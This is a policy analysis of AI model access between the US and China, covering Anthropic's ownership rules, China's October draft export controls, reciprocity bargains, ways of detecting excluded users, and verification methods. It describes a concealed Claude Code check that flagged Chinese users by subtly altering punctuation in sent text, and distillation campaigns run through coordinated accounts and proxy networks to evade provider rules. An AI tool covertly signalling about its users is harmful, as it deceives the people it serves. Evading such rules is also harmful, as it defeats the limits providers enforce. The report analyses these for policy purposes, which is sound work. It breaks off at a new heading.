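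OpenAI's behaviour fits this reading. It accepted the government's request in June, and in July it confirmed and defended its sales to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore. If the directive had made American developers nervous about Chinese customers in general, OpenAI would have had good reason to adopt an ownership rule that month.

Anthropic's voluntary country rules stayed in force throughout the directive. They had begun nine months before it and outlasted it, and from 1 July they were again the main barrier to a company in Shenzhen buying Fable 5. Comparing how long the two lasted is slightly unfair, because Lutnick imposed the licence requirement only "until further notice" and the dispute was about a problem that Anthropic could fix.

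Government involvement is more likely to displace a developer's own rules for the newest models, if the developer and the government choose the first users together. If these previews before general release become routine, they could shut out Chinese companies more effectively than any contract term, but only until general release, when the developer's own rules would apply.

The November rule could weaken companies' voluntary limits. A Chinese developer that can't rent enough chips to train a strong model has more reason to buy access to an American one, or to copy it, so American developers may lose more sales by refusing such customers. However, the rule also pushes data centres to record who ultimately owns their customers. Some cloud companies that would have to keep these records also sell access to models, and they would find it harder to claim that checking ownership is impractical.

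## Do rivals restrain themselves in return?

In October 2026, four months after the US directive against Anthropic, China's government proposed export limits on its own developers' most capable models. There is little sign that Beijing proposed them in return for anything American companies had done, and the draft rules would leave most foreign users with access to Chinese models.

### Reciprocity, retaliation and self-interest

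Under reciprocity, each side holds back because the other does. Under retaliation, one side denies the other something because the other did so first. Under parallel self-interest, each side has its own reasons for a limit and would keep it whatever the other did.

Restraint is reciprocal only if each side gives up something that the other wants it to give up. If Anthropic refuses to serve Northlake in Shenzhen, and Beijing responds by stopping an American robotics firm from downloading a Chinese model, both firms are worse off and neither side has done anything the other wanted. Refusing to sell Claude to Chinese companies doesn't qualify as reciprocal restraint, because Beijing wants them to be able to buy it. American developers want Chinese laboratories to stop distilling American models. Each government might want the other to keep AI hacking tools away from criminals, so that is a more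 promising subject for an exchange.

The best way to tell why a country adopted a limit is to see what it does when the other side changes its policy. If American companies started selling to China, a Chinese limit based on self-interest would stay, while a retaliatory one should end. Timing is weaker evidence, because governments often prepare a measure for months and then publish it when it suits them.

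### The July consultations

China began to consider limits around the time of the US directive. In July 2026, Reuters reported, via Business Standard, that Chinese authorities had spent a month asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models. The talks concerned the companies' unreleased models. Reuters cited three people familiar with the discussions, who did not describe a decision or timetable.

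The timing fits retaliation, but not very well. Washington had lifted its directive by 1 July, yet the work in Beijing continued into October. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster later said that the revision of the export rules began in the first half of the year, which could mean any time from January to the end of June.

### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

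The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked them against existing models:

- **Training computation of at least 10²⁶ operations.** No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October. The largest were at about a fifth of it.
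- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models qualified, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **A place in the global top ten.** The ranking can be for overall performance, but also for safety, usage or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't say whose ranking counts.

The parameter threshold will matter more over time. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

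How a covered model reaches foreign users matters as much as its size. The table draws on the commerce ministry's published answers to questions about the draft and a summary by the law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| How foreigners would use a restricted Chinese model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or web service | No export licence needed |
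| Small version running on the user's own device | No export licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence needed |
| New open-weight release | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Provider's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| A foreign company's servers, under a private contract | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says automatic approval would let companies export almost as soon as they file, so on paper an American firm could still send requests to Kimi K3 or download its published weights. But the draft bans some exports outright, including AI tools that write and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

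The comment period ended on 15 November, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the proposed changes as a consultation draft. One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

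#### Is the draft aimed at the United States?

The commerce ministry says the revision is not directed at any country. The text supports this, since a company in Nairobi would need the same licence as one in Ohio. Anthropic's rule, by contrast, allows access from most of the world but excludes companies with particular owners.

Officials could still approve Kenyan applications in a day and leave American ones unanswered. China has used export licensing against the US before. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China put controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to US tariffs. In 2020, China added algorithms to this catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

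The commerce ministry had also complained about American developers' country limits five weeks before the draft. On 8 September, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The ministry replied the next day that some American AI companies were abusing their market position by imposing broad regional restrictions in their user agreements, according to *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. It promised countermeasures only if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies in the name of stopping distillation, and did not threaten to answer Anthropic's terms of service with a limit of its own.

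Self-interest better explains what China's controls cover. ChinaTalk says that some protect intellectual property and others protect state security, and that the catalogue has recently listed technologies whose production China dominates. The new registration rule also covers any sale of Chinese AI technology to a foreign owner. Beijing had already forced Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore, and the new rules would make such a deal easier to stop. China would have these motives whether or not Anthropic restricted Chinese customers.

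The ban on exporting AI hacking tools comes closest to restraint that Americans would welcome. American developers had already restricted their own strongest cyber models to approved users. Each side benefits from keeping such tools away from criminals whether or not the other does the same, so both are probably acting independently out of self-interest here too, though that shared interest could become the basis for an agreement.

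### What DeepSeek and MiniMax received

A week after the draft appeared, the state broadcaster's affiliate reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had gone through the new procedure. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval, but the post says the companies completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. The Chinese wording in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* also describes registration. The companies can't have received a licence under the new rules because the rules had not taken effect.

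This is decent evidence that Beijing was not trying to stop open-weight releases in October. But it comes from a state-affiliated account with an interest in calming the industry, and it covers only two companies in the first week. Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax had a model above 2 trillion parameters on ChinaTalk's list, so the successor to Kimi K3 would be a harder test. The post contrasted China with the United States, which it accused of using export bans to protect its dominance. A government that wanted to claim it was matching American restraint would be unlikely to say that.

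### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, which restricts it as a buyer, but it withheld nothing of its own from Americans. The ban also helps Anthropic enforce a rule that already excluded Alibaba.

The Decoder also reports that the company told staff to delete all Claude models. Customers never hold Claude's weights, so this presumably meant removing Claude from the staff's tools. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the hidden code that reportedly prompted the ban was an experiment from March to counter account abuse and distillation, and that stronger safeguards had since replaced it.

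A company that learned a programming tool might be flagging its engineers would have an obvious reason to ban it, even if Anthropic had no country limit. Alibaba may also have wanted to avoid further accusations of distillation or to move its staff to Qwen. If Alibaba were retaliating, we might expect it to lift the ban once Anthropic readmitted Chinese companies, but if it was worried about surveillance, it would want to inspect the code first.

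### Why the two sides have little to swap

American developers mostly sell hosted access, while Chinese developers publish weights. An exchange of one for the other would be lopsided in several ways.

Suppose Anthropic agreed to serve Chinese companies, and Moonshot agreed in return to keep publishing its best models. If the agreement broke down after a year, Anthropic could immediately cut off every Chinese customer. Moonshot could withhold its next model, but American companies would keep all the weights they had downloaded. Chinese companies would keep only Claude's past answers, though a laboratory that had collected millions of them might still consider the exchange fair.

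Moonshot also couldn't deny published weights to American firms without denying them to users in every other country, and ChinaTalk credits open release with winning Chinese developers their worldwide users. Beijing could leave weights alone and restrict hosted access by country instead, but the October draft exempts hosted access.

Chinese breaches would also be easier to detect than American ones. Anyone can tell within minutes whether Moonshot has published a model, whereas an American developer could sell quietly to a subsidiary in Singapore for months. Slow discovery makes cheating more attractive, so Beijing would have more reason than Washington to insist on monitoring.

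The two sides also differ in who can make the deal. China's government decides on its export licences, but Anthropic controls its own ownership rule, so American negotiators can't trade it away. Since the June directive, a promise of access from Anthropic has been worth less. Anthropic's consent wouldn't be enough to open the Chinese consumer market either, because Beijing had told its own technology companies not to offer ChatGPT.

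The two governments disagree about which side has been generous so far. The Chinese commerce ministry says that American companies freely use China's open models, and have disclosed distilling them heavily, but don't let Chinese companies do the same with American models. American officials believe Chinese laboratories have taken outputs from American models that they had no right to.

### Bargains that might work

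Most arrangements for mutual restraint were designed for weapons. None of those below was designed for a company's limits on which countries get its models, so they would need some adapting.

#### Commitments that wait for others

A conditional commitment binds a party only once enough others have made it too. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay a model also depends on other companies, because it applies if all of Anthropic's rivals have better safeguards.

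Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could each promise to refuse Chinese-controlled customers from the day the last of them signs, so that none loses business to a rival while waiting. But Microsoft could then block the arrangement by not signing. If three signatures were enough, it could stay out and be the only one of the four selling to those customers. The wait for the last signature can also be long. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was finished in 1996 but is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and some of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

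American companies would also face antitrust problems if they made such promises to one another. Governments could make them more safely. For example, two governments could agree to require licenses for exporting AI hacking tools once both had passed the necessary rules.

#### One step for another

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower should announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule, and invite the other to match it. If the other did, the first would take a slightly larger step. Something like this happened without a treaty in the autumn of 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later.

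An American developer could announce that it will give only vetted defenders access to new cyber abilities for the first 90 days, and invite Chinese laboratories to delay publishing the weights of models with similar abilities for the same period. Each side would give up something different, but both would gain time to fix software.

Mistakes are the main danger. The simplest strategy for such exchanges is tit for tat, which Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). A player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. If Washington wrongly concludes that a Chinese laboratory broke the 90-day rule and responds in kind, Beijing will copy that response, Washington will copy Beijing's, and the retaliation will continue for as long as both follow the strategy.

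If each side has a 5 percent chance per quarter of falsely accusing the other, the chance of at least one false accusation within two years is 56 percent. Forgiveness helps limit the retaliation that follows. If each side ignores one apparent breach in three, a feud that has begun lasts three retaliations on average, but a third of real cheating also goes unpunished.

#### Access in return for inspection

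Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. Cullen O'Keefe borrowed from this tradition in *Chips for Peace* (2024), which proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely, and coordinate to stop countries outside the group from undercutting them.

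On a smaller scale, Anthropic could give Northlake access to Claude if the firm agreed to outside audits to verify that it wasn't training models on Claude's answers or passing those answers to its parent's other customers. Hosted access suits such a deal better than reactors do, because a provider can switch it off after a breach. But audits would do little to address Anthropic's fear that Chinese authorities could compel the firm to cooperate, since they could do so soon after an audit ended.

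China is also unlikely to accept restraint on its own frontier models in exchange for using American ones. The nuclear bargain appealed most to countries that had no bomb and little prospect of one, while Chinese AI developers were only months behind. A country such as Indonesia might find the terms more attractive. But the United States and China are both courting such countries, so a country that dislikes the conditions on one side's offer can take the other's. The Chinese commerce ministry promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the G7 has discussed access for "trusted partners".

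| Arrangement | Trigger | Response to a breach | Way back after a mistaken accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | A set number of parties have signed | Other parties may suspend their own promise | The promise resumes when a neutral reviewer finds no breach |
| One step for another | One side takes an announced first step | The other withholds a step of equal size, for a fixed time | The response expires on schedule, and the next step goes ahead |
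| Access for inspection | The customer or country passes an inspection | The provider suspends access | A second inspection within a deadline, with limited service in the meantime |

Inspections may not defuse a dispute if the accuser disregards their findings. In March 2003 international inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States still invaded.

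### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI repeatedly since September 2026, mostly about accidents and weapons. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they discussed AI during trade talks just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

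Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes November remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the agenda. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology. He described the incident channel as still being set up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remarks, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), were more general. He said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xi and President Biden had already reached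 a similar agreement in 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these accounts of the agenda includes access to models. Trump came close to ruling it out in September when he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than the three to eight months researchers have measured for open-weight models. Bessent also thinks American laboratories must stay ahead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

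The dialogue has at least continued despite a dispute over access to hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. China's foreign ministry said this violated understandings between the two countries and warned of "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety that week. Apparently neither government makes talks about accidents depend on what the other will sell. This protects the talks, but it also means they put no pressure on anyone's access rules.

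The incident channel could still help with a later bargain. If Anthropic again accused a Chinese laboratory of running thousands of fraudulent accounts, officials could use the channel to compare evidence before either government imposed sanctions. They would first have to agree that distillation counts as an incident, but China's commerce ministry says it is normal industry practice.

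## How can a provider detect users it has excluded?

A provider's country rules depend on where a user is and who owns the user's employer, but the provider can't observe either directly. A request to Claude contains text, an account key and a few technical details, so the provider has to infer both facts from incomplete clues.

### What each clue can establish

A network address shows where a connection appears to come from, which for someone at home is usually the right country. But companies often route all their staff's traffic through one office, and some users connect through VPNs, so an address in Singapore is weak evidence that the user is there. An address in Shenzhen is stronger evidence of the user's location, because hardly anyone would pretend to be in a place where the service is unavailable. In either case, the address does not show who owns the company using the service.

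Payment details are most useful for linking accounts. Anthropic noticed, for example, that accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods. Payment details are less useful for showing who ultimately pays. When ByteDance reimbursed its engineers for personal subscriptions, Anthropic would probably have seen only the engineers' own payments. A Chinese bank card also doesn't prove that a user is excluded, since it may belong to a student in Boston whom Anthropic accepts.

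An identity document gives a name and usually a nationality, and a matching selfie suggests that the holder was present at the check. Neither shows where that person works or who will use the account a month later. Anthropic doesn't exclude people by citizenship alone, so it should not reject a user just for holding a Chinese passport. It also should not accept a user just for holding a French passport, since that person may work for ByteDance in Paris.

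Corporate records are the most direct evidence for applying an ownership rule, but they can be hard to interpret. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands, so checking only the place of registration would not identify either as Chinese. A subsidiary's entry in a company register may name only its immediate shareholder, so the provider must trace ownership upwards one company at a time. Shareholding records also don't show control through contracts or loans. A provider can ask customers to declare their ultimate owner, which costs little and gives it clear grounds to close the account if the declaration is false.

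### Accounts that act together

Patterns of use across many accounts can expose an operation that looks harmless one account at a time. Anthropic's February 2026 post on distillation includes an approximation of a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give "complete and transparent reasoning". Any consultancy might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

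The company says it then traced the accounts using technical data attached to the requests, which led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it used similar data and the servers involved, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. The timing alone would prove little, since many developers release models on similar schedules.

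Coordinated use of a model can be legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes several common methods of copying a model. A copier may ask the model to write out its reasoning, to criticise reasoning that the copier supplies, or to explain how it would grade an answer. According to the brief, detection is hard because each method also has benign uses. For example, a company that sells maths tutoring could make all three kinds of request.

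Usage patterns are also better evidence of copying than of nationality, because a laboratory in California that copied Claude would produce much the same traffic as one in Beijing. This matters less for OpenAI because it suspended Alibaba-linked users in June 2026 for suspected distillation, according to The Next Web. It didn't have to show that a Chinese parent company made them ineligible, but it did have to connect them to Alibaba, and it's unclear what evidence it used.

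Identifying excluded users by their requests works worst when those requests are ordinary. A ByteDance engineer fixing a bug sends requests like any other engineer's, and a student in Beijing who wants help with an essay is even less conspicuous. A provider could become very good at catching distillation and still miss most of the people its country rule excludes.

### Anthropic's identity checks

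Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, but only for some users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may face a check when trying to use certain capabilities, as part of routine procedures, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic requires an original government ID and does not accept scans or digital licences. It estimates that a check typically takes less than five minutes.

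Its list of reasons for banning an account after an identity check includes "account creation from an unsupported location". A passport can't show where its owner was when they opened an account, so such a ban must rest on other records. The identity check may simply prompt someone to look at them. That could explain some of the inconsistent results that users with Chinese passports reported, though the bans could also have been unrelated to country.

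An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. Anthropic also says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but it allows Persona to use the data to improve Persona's fraud prevention, which is a somewhat wider purpose.

According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona also makes templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If this data leaks, users can't easily change it the way they could change a password. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face the check. It also cites a GAO warning about concentrating sensitive identity data with vendors.

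Gadget Review reports that the privacy policy behind these checks, in effect since 8 July, covers the individual plans (Free, Pro and Max), so the checks are relevant to ByteDance's engineers with personal subscriptions. A company such as Northlake would be more likely to apply for a business account, and a selfie of its office manager would not reveal a connection to Shenzhen.

### The hidden check in Claude Code

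The hidden code that reportedly led Alibaba to ban Claude Code became public at the end of June 2026. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes how it worked. If a user's requests went through a proxy, Claude Code checked whether the computer's clock was set to a mainland Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI laboratory. It then reported the result to Anthropic by slightly changing the punctuation and date format in a line of text sent with each request, which users would see as an ordinary date.

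The release notes did not mention the check, and Anthropic had scrambled its code so that a simple search wouldn't find it. Anthropic removed the check within days of its discovery. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it an experiment that stronger safeguards had since replaced, and said the team had been meaning to remove it for a while. The security company Malwarebytes noted on 7 July, in *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what happened. Malwarebytes also suggested that the US directive of 12 June might have prompted the check, but this can't be right if the code had been in the tool since early April, as The Decoder reports.

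The check apparently sent little information. Websites routinely learn a visitor's time zone, and nobody has shown that this code read anyone's files. Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. A developer known as Thereallo, who analysed the code, called it a "serious breach of user trust", according to Ars Technica (2026). A Reddit user who also exposed it pointed out that Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so a company willing to hide one function there could hide a worse one. He also argued that skilled attackers could easily evade the check.

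If he was right about that, the check was not worthwhile, because it would have caught mainly careless users and it gave permitted customers a reason to distrust the product. Malwarebytes advised concerned developers to inspect what their AI tools send and to avoid depending on a single assistant. Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since a check works less well once people know about it. But it could have disclosed that Claude Code collects time zones and network settings to enforce regional rules without explaining how it weighs them. In July, Free Press Journal, citing the *Financial Times*, listed computer time zones among the signals that Anthropic monitors, so the company may still use them.

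A device's time zone setting is also an unreliable clue to its user's location, because someone who returns to France from China without resetting their laptop still appears to be in China.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. For example, a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, of which 50,000 belong to excluded users. If its detector flags 80 percent of those 50,000 accounts and 1 percent of the rest, it correctly flags 40,000 accounts and wrongly flags 99,500.

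The detector flags 40,000 excluded users, but it also flags 1 percent of the 9,950,000 permitted users, or 99,500. Only about 29 percent of the flags are correct, so a provider that closed every flagged account would remove roughly five permitted users for every two excluded ones.

A second check can fix much of this. Suppose the provider asks all 139,500 flagged users for documents, which catches 90 percent of the excluded users among them but wrongly fails 2 percent of the permitted ones.

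| Stage | Excluded users | Permitted users | Excluded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the detector | 40,000 | 99,500 | 29% |
| Also fail the document check | 36,000 | 1,990 | 95% |

The provider now closes accounts with reasonable confidence, although 14,000 excluded users still have access. The calculation assumes that the detector and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If the detector flags the consultant from Lyon because of her time zone, and the reviewer treats the same time zone as confirmation, the review adds no new evidence.

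Permitted users bear much of the burden. If each check takes five minutes, the 99,500 people whom the detector wrongly flagged spend about 8,300 hours in total handing over documents and proving that they are allowed to use the model. If one in twenty refuses, the provider loses almost 5,000 legitimate customers. The provider also pays for the checks and for staff to hear appeals, which gives it a reason to keep the appeals process small.

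A detector's flags are more often right when the provider checks only a smaller group in which excluded users are more common. In a group of 100,000 accounts where one in ten belongs to an excluded user, the same detector would flag 8,000 accounts correctly and 900 wrongly, so about 90 percent of its flags would be right. This is a good argument for selective checks, but it also tempts providers to select people by nationality.

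An error rate of 1 percent for permitted users overall can hide a much higher rate for some of them. Suppose 200,000 of the invented provider's permitted users are Chinese citizens living abroad, and the detector wrongly flags 20,000 of them, out of 99,500 wrong flags in total. Their chance of being wrongly flagged is then 10 percent, compared with about 0.8 percent for other permitted users. A provider could check for this by comparing how often users of different nationalities pass the second check. Anthropic has published no such figures.

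### What an intermediary hides

A reseller proxy hides its customers from the provider. If it mixes distillation with other requests, as the network Anthropic described did, it also makes the pattern of distillation harder to detect. Closing the proxy's accounts cuts off everyone using them but doesn't reveal who they were, so the provider can't recognise them if they return through another proxy.

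Legitimate intermediaries hide users too. The translation firm in Lyon knows roughly where its readers are, but Anthropic sees only the firm. A provider can require such customers to enforce the regional policy on their own users, as Anthropic does, but it then depends on small firms to do a job that large AI companies find difficult.

Cloud companies are the most important intermediaries because they open the accounts, send the bills and handle the traffic, so they have evidence that the developer lacks. Anthropic has said that proxy networks spread their requests across its API and third-party cloud platforms. If a campaign split 20,000 accounts evenly between the developer and a cloud company, each might see only an unremarkable campaign of 10,000 unless they shared information.

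A cloud partner can also notice a problem first. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* reports that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft helped find signs that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for training.

To enforce an ownership rule, a cloud partner would have to identify a customer's ultimate owner before giving it access to the restricted model, watch for coordinated accounts, and tell the developer when it closes one. It would not need to share customers' documents or prompts. Telling the developer whether the ownership rule excludes a customer would often be enough, provided the developer could trust the answer.

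### What the companies tell each other

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement since March 2025 to share some information about threats. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include the three largest American cloud companies as well as the main developers.

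Forum members may share information about model weaknesses, dangerous capabilities and threats. The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and information about them can include likely attackers and technical signs of an attack. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, such as detecting unauthorised access or improving safeguards. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures.

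*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms, according to people familiar with the matter. Anthropic said in February that it was also sharing technical indicators with cloud providers and the authorities.

The agreement suits distillation much better than country limits. A network of fraudulent accounts that is copying Claude may try GPT next, so OpenAI benefits from a warning. But if Anthropic discovers that a hotel chain in Spain has a Chinese owner, OpenAI may be happy to keep the chain as a customer. Sharing customer lists would also raise antitrust problems. The Forum says it designed its system to comply with antitrust law, and the system's narrow scope probably helps.

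### Proposals for know-your-customer rules

Some researchers want the law to require customer checks, as it does for banks. In an early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim recommended that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI, especially cloud companies, to know who their customers are. They credit Microsoft with suggesting the idea earlier. By February 2024 the Biden administration was planning bank-style rules for AI companies, according to GZERO Media (2024).

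Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with customers who rent enough chips to develop a frontier model. Those customers are few and spend a great deal, so checking them is relatively cheap. A know-your-customer duty on model providers would cover anyone with a chatbot subscription. Companies can also know who a customer is and still sell to it, as Microsoft does with ByteDance, so a know-your-customer law would enforce a country limit only if another rule specified whom to exclude.

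Congress has concentrated on distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The bill would direct the government to identify and punish foreign entities that copy American models without permission.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill, sponsored by Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, covers entities that have their headquarters in one of the four countries or take direction from a company from one of them (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Northlake's Singapore office would qualify if it took orders from a company in Shenzhen. Such control is closer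 to what worries Anthropic than a 50 percent shareholding, but much harder to look up. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, which might help companies decide what to report to each other.

#### The objections

*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the fullest case against such duties, using American banking as a warning. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and by Cato's count the reporting regime cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority. The last figure understates the benefit because it omits any use other agencies made of the reports and any crime the rules deterred, but 28 million reports are still a lot to search.

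Cato also expects companies that face penalties for missing a risky customer to flag every doubtful case. It gives the example of a security tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who type the same request. The provider can tell them apart only by asking what they're doing, and the criminal will lie. This objection is weaker against a country limit, because outside records can often confirm who owns a company but not what it intends to do.

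Checking who owns a customer and monitoring how it uses a model both raise privacy concerns. Anyone who stole records of what thousands of companies ask an AI model about their own security would learn where each one is vulnerable. Researchers or journalists who know that a provider keeps such records may stop asking legitimate questions. Checking only ownership would collect less information, which is a reason to keep it separate from monitoring use.

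Penalties could also make discrimination worse. Banks that fear fines sometimes drop whole categories of customers because examining each one costs more than the business is worth. An AI provider that fears penalties might similarly turn away anyone with a Chinese passport, including the software engineer in Singapore whom even Anthropic's rule allows. OpenAI's objection to deciding access by nationality alone would be a good argument against this. A law could reduce the risk by penalising only providers that skipped a reasonable check, and by giving rejected customers a right to an explanation and an appeal.

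Cato accepts identity checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. These partners have applied for something unusual, and there are few enough of them that the developer can examine each one properly. It cannot do this for 10 million ordinary accounts, whose holders are asking for routine access.

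## How could outsiders check that a provider keeps its limits?

When Anthropic announces that it closes accounts controlled from China, the public has only the company's word for it. Anthropic may be telling the truth, but it could make the same announcement even if its checks caught only one excluded customer in ten. To confirm the claim, an outsider would need evidence that Anthropic doesn't control.

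Most of the independent evidence so far, such as the reports about ByteDance's Claude subscriptions and Microsoft's growth in China, has come from leaks. Leaks can be accurate, but they come unpredictably, and a year without one isn't evidence that a limit held.

### Five separate claims

A provider that promises not to serve Chinese-controlled companies is making several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

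- **The rule is in force.** The published terms show this.
- **The customer list includes nobody whom the rule excludes.** A checker needs the customers' names, and ownership records that the provider didn't write.
- **Partners apply the same rule.** Amazon keeps the records of customers who buy Claude on its cloud, so an audit of Anthropic alone could miss them.
- **The company acts on what it finds.** This takes dated records of warnings, reviews and closures, including the cases in which staff decided to do nothing.
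- **No excluded party has a copy of the weights.** A customer that runs its own copy doesn't need an account, so it would not appear on the list.

OpenAI could pass a perfect audit of its own accounts in the same week that Microsoft sold GPT models to ByteDance.

### What the verification research was designed for

Researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could check each other's AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and has not been peer reviewed. A verifier has to confirm that the owner is using the chips as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

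Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which monitor chips:

1. Security features built into a chip could make it log traces of what it runs.
2. Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors could measure things like power use to estimate how much computing a data centre did. The verifier would re-run samples of the declared work on trusted machines, then check that all the declared work adds up to the estimated total.

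The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

The chip layers can't verify a customer limit, however well engineers build them. If Northlake's Singapore office sent a request to a GPT model, a perfect log would show only which model turned which input into which output. An outsider would need billing records and company registers to learn that the account belonged to a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company.

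#### Accounting for all the work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", which partly applies to checking a provider's limits. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and lets a verifier check it, to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

An auditor could similarly compare the work a provider's chips did for customers with the usage it billed to named accounts. A large gap would suggest that the accounts left out some customers. But a prohibited customer needs far less computing than a prohibited training run, so this comparison could miss one. If an auditor traced 99.5 percent of Anthropic's sales to named accounts, the remaining 0.5 percent would have been worth about $85 million in the third quarter of 2026, enough to include a very large customer.

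#### Comparing lists without revealing them

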